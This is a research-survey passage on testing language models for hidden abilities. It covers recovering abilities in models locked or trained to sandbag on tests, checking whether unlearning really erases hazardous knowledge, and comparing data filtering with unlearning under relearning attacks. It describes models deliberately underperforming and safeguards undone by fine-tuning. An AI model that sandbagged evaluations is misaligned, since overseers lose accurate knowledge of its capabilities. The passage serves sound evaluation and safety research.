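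Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration works even when the model gives it a very low probability, because the training pushes hardest on the least probable tokens in the demonstration. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can only reward answers that the model samples. In one of their methods, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model generate 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained it on the best 64 from each. This often worked when the locked model was already right some of the time. It worked poorly for mathematics when the model had been trained to imitate one that could do very little mathematics, and it failed when the model had been trained to output random tokens. When reinforcement learning fails to recover an ability, the ability may therefore still be intact, and the correct answers may just be too improbable for the model to sample.

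The results may overstate how easily hidden abilities can usually be recovered, because the models were locked by only a short round of fine-tuning. In a test with very small models, those locked throughout their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though this was still a small number of examples.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main result on a larger model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of models that had been trained to do badly on tests. But the same training sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to do badly. An improvement after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of suppressed ability, unless the tester knows how much a model without suppressed ability would improve.

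### Recovering unlearned facts

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, for example facts that could help someone build a weapon. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of success. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The information is gone if

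$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity tells us nothing about the other. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, such as the years of different historical events, then retrain the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, the retraining data doesn't reveal the test answers. If accuracy on the held-out facts rises, those facts must have remained in the model after unlearning.

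They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using questions about historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous science. Retraining used 628 questions, and each test used 157. When unlearning had left the model's other knowledge largely intact, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

That ratio slightly overstates recovery, because a model can score about 25% on four-choice questions by guessing. If the original model scores 75%, an 88% recovery means the unlearned model scores 66%. Subtracting the 25% from both scores shows that the unlearned model has regained about 82% of the original's knowledge.

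The control used a set of invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen this set scored at most 31.2% on questions about some of the people after retraining on the others, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about the test questions. In the main exception, Deeb and Roger taught a model these birth years by fine-tuning, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods, two of which kept recovery below 35%. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, so tests that use them can overstate how well an unlearning method works.

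More recent results on unlearning are mostly similar. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no method, including the paper's own, withstood fine-tuning. After 200 steps, the models regained nearly all their performance on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. For the older methods, even training on Wikipedia articles was enough to restore performance. General articles are very unlikely to teach the answers to specialised biology questions, so that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

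### Models that never learned

Developers can try to keep a model from learning an ability by removing the relevant text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first filtered out documents containing terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final training stage, and the resulting models showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

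They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the topic, but it quickly undid a safeguard added after pretraining. We would expect this if the filtered models had little knowledge to recover.

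Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge when the prompt supplies it. The filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The safeguard added after pretraining reduced their performance on these questions, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with passages in the prompt.

The resistance also does not last indefinitely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared this with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the unwanted topic. Models with 1.8 billion parameters needed the following numbers of tokens to catch up.

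| How the medical knowledge was kept out or suppressed | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary pretraining | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 |
| Hiding medical tokens from the training loss only | 3 |
| Removing medical tokens from the text | 13 |

The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models but recovered first. Larger models needed a smaller share of the original training compute to catch up, and this share fell faster with model size for RMU than for filtering.

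The advantage of filtering whole documents is much smaller here than in O'Brien and colleagues' results, where it was more than tenfold. The two studies used different topics, unlearning methods and measures of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered aggressively, to let as little as possible through. Even small amounts of text that get past a filter can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. A filtered model is therefore a good but imperfect control for a relearning test.

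### Unlearning that resists retraining

Lee and colleagues tried to get the benefit of filtering without repeating pretraining. Their method, UNDO, starts with an ordinary unlearned model, damages a copy by shrinking its weights and adding noise, and trains the copy to imitate the undamaged version. This training restores the behaviour that the unlearned model still shows, but does little to rebuild the suppressed behaviour. In the experiments with Korean and arithmetic, the strongest version resisted 500 steps of retraining about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute.

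The gain was less clear on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. UNDO slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest the imitation stage was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Other new methods also slow recovery to some extent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to models that had the same accuracy on the unlearned facts before retraining. Adding its method, MCU, consistently lowered their accuracy on those facts after retraining. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a method called FRP. Models unlearned with FRP recovered the least when the retraining data mixed forgotten and ordinary text, but the ranking of methods was less stable when the data contained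 only one kind. Some models looked robust after retraining on ordinary text but recovered most of the forgotten content when the data included some of it.

Anyone who claims that a model resists relearning therefore has to state the data and the amount of training used to test it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains every model on 50 documents for at most 500 steps, and claims only to rank methods under those conditions. O'Brien and colleagues' test ran for 20 times as many steps, so resisting relearning in the shorter test is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

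### Which test answers which question

Sampling estimates how often a model shows a behaviour on given prompts. A prompt search looks for what a determined user could get from the same weights, and fine-tuning measures how much training someone who can change the weights would need to get the behaviour. Sampling and prompt searches matter most for a model that people can use only through a company's service. Once a developer publishes the weights, fine-tuning matters as well, because users can train the model however they like. Some companies keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that such a company could reapply its unlearning update after each customer's training with little computation.

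Fine-tuning results are hardest to interpret for the largest models, because nobody is likely to pretrain a second one as a control. An evaluator can instead choose training data that couldn't have taught the ability, such as the single demonstration, the set of independent facts and the collection of unrelated articles in the experiments above. If the ability appears anyway, the model probably had it already. If it appears only after thousands of relevant examples, the result shows how much data was needed, but not whether the model had the ability before.

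Further training is better suited to testing for knowledge and skills than for tendencies. Almost any capable model can learn to insult people from a few examples, because its earlier training already taught it what an insult is. Fast relearning would then show that the model could write insults, but would not be evidence that it tended to. The rate of insults after fine-tuning also doesn't estimate the original model's rate, because fine-tuning changes the rate. To find the original rate, a tester still has to measure the original model's output probabilities.
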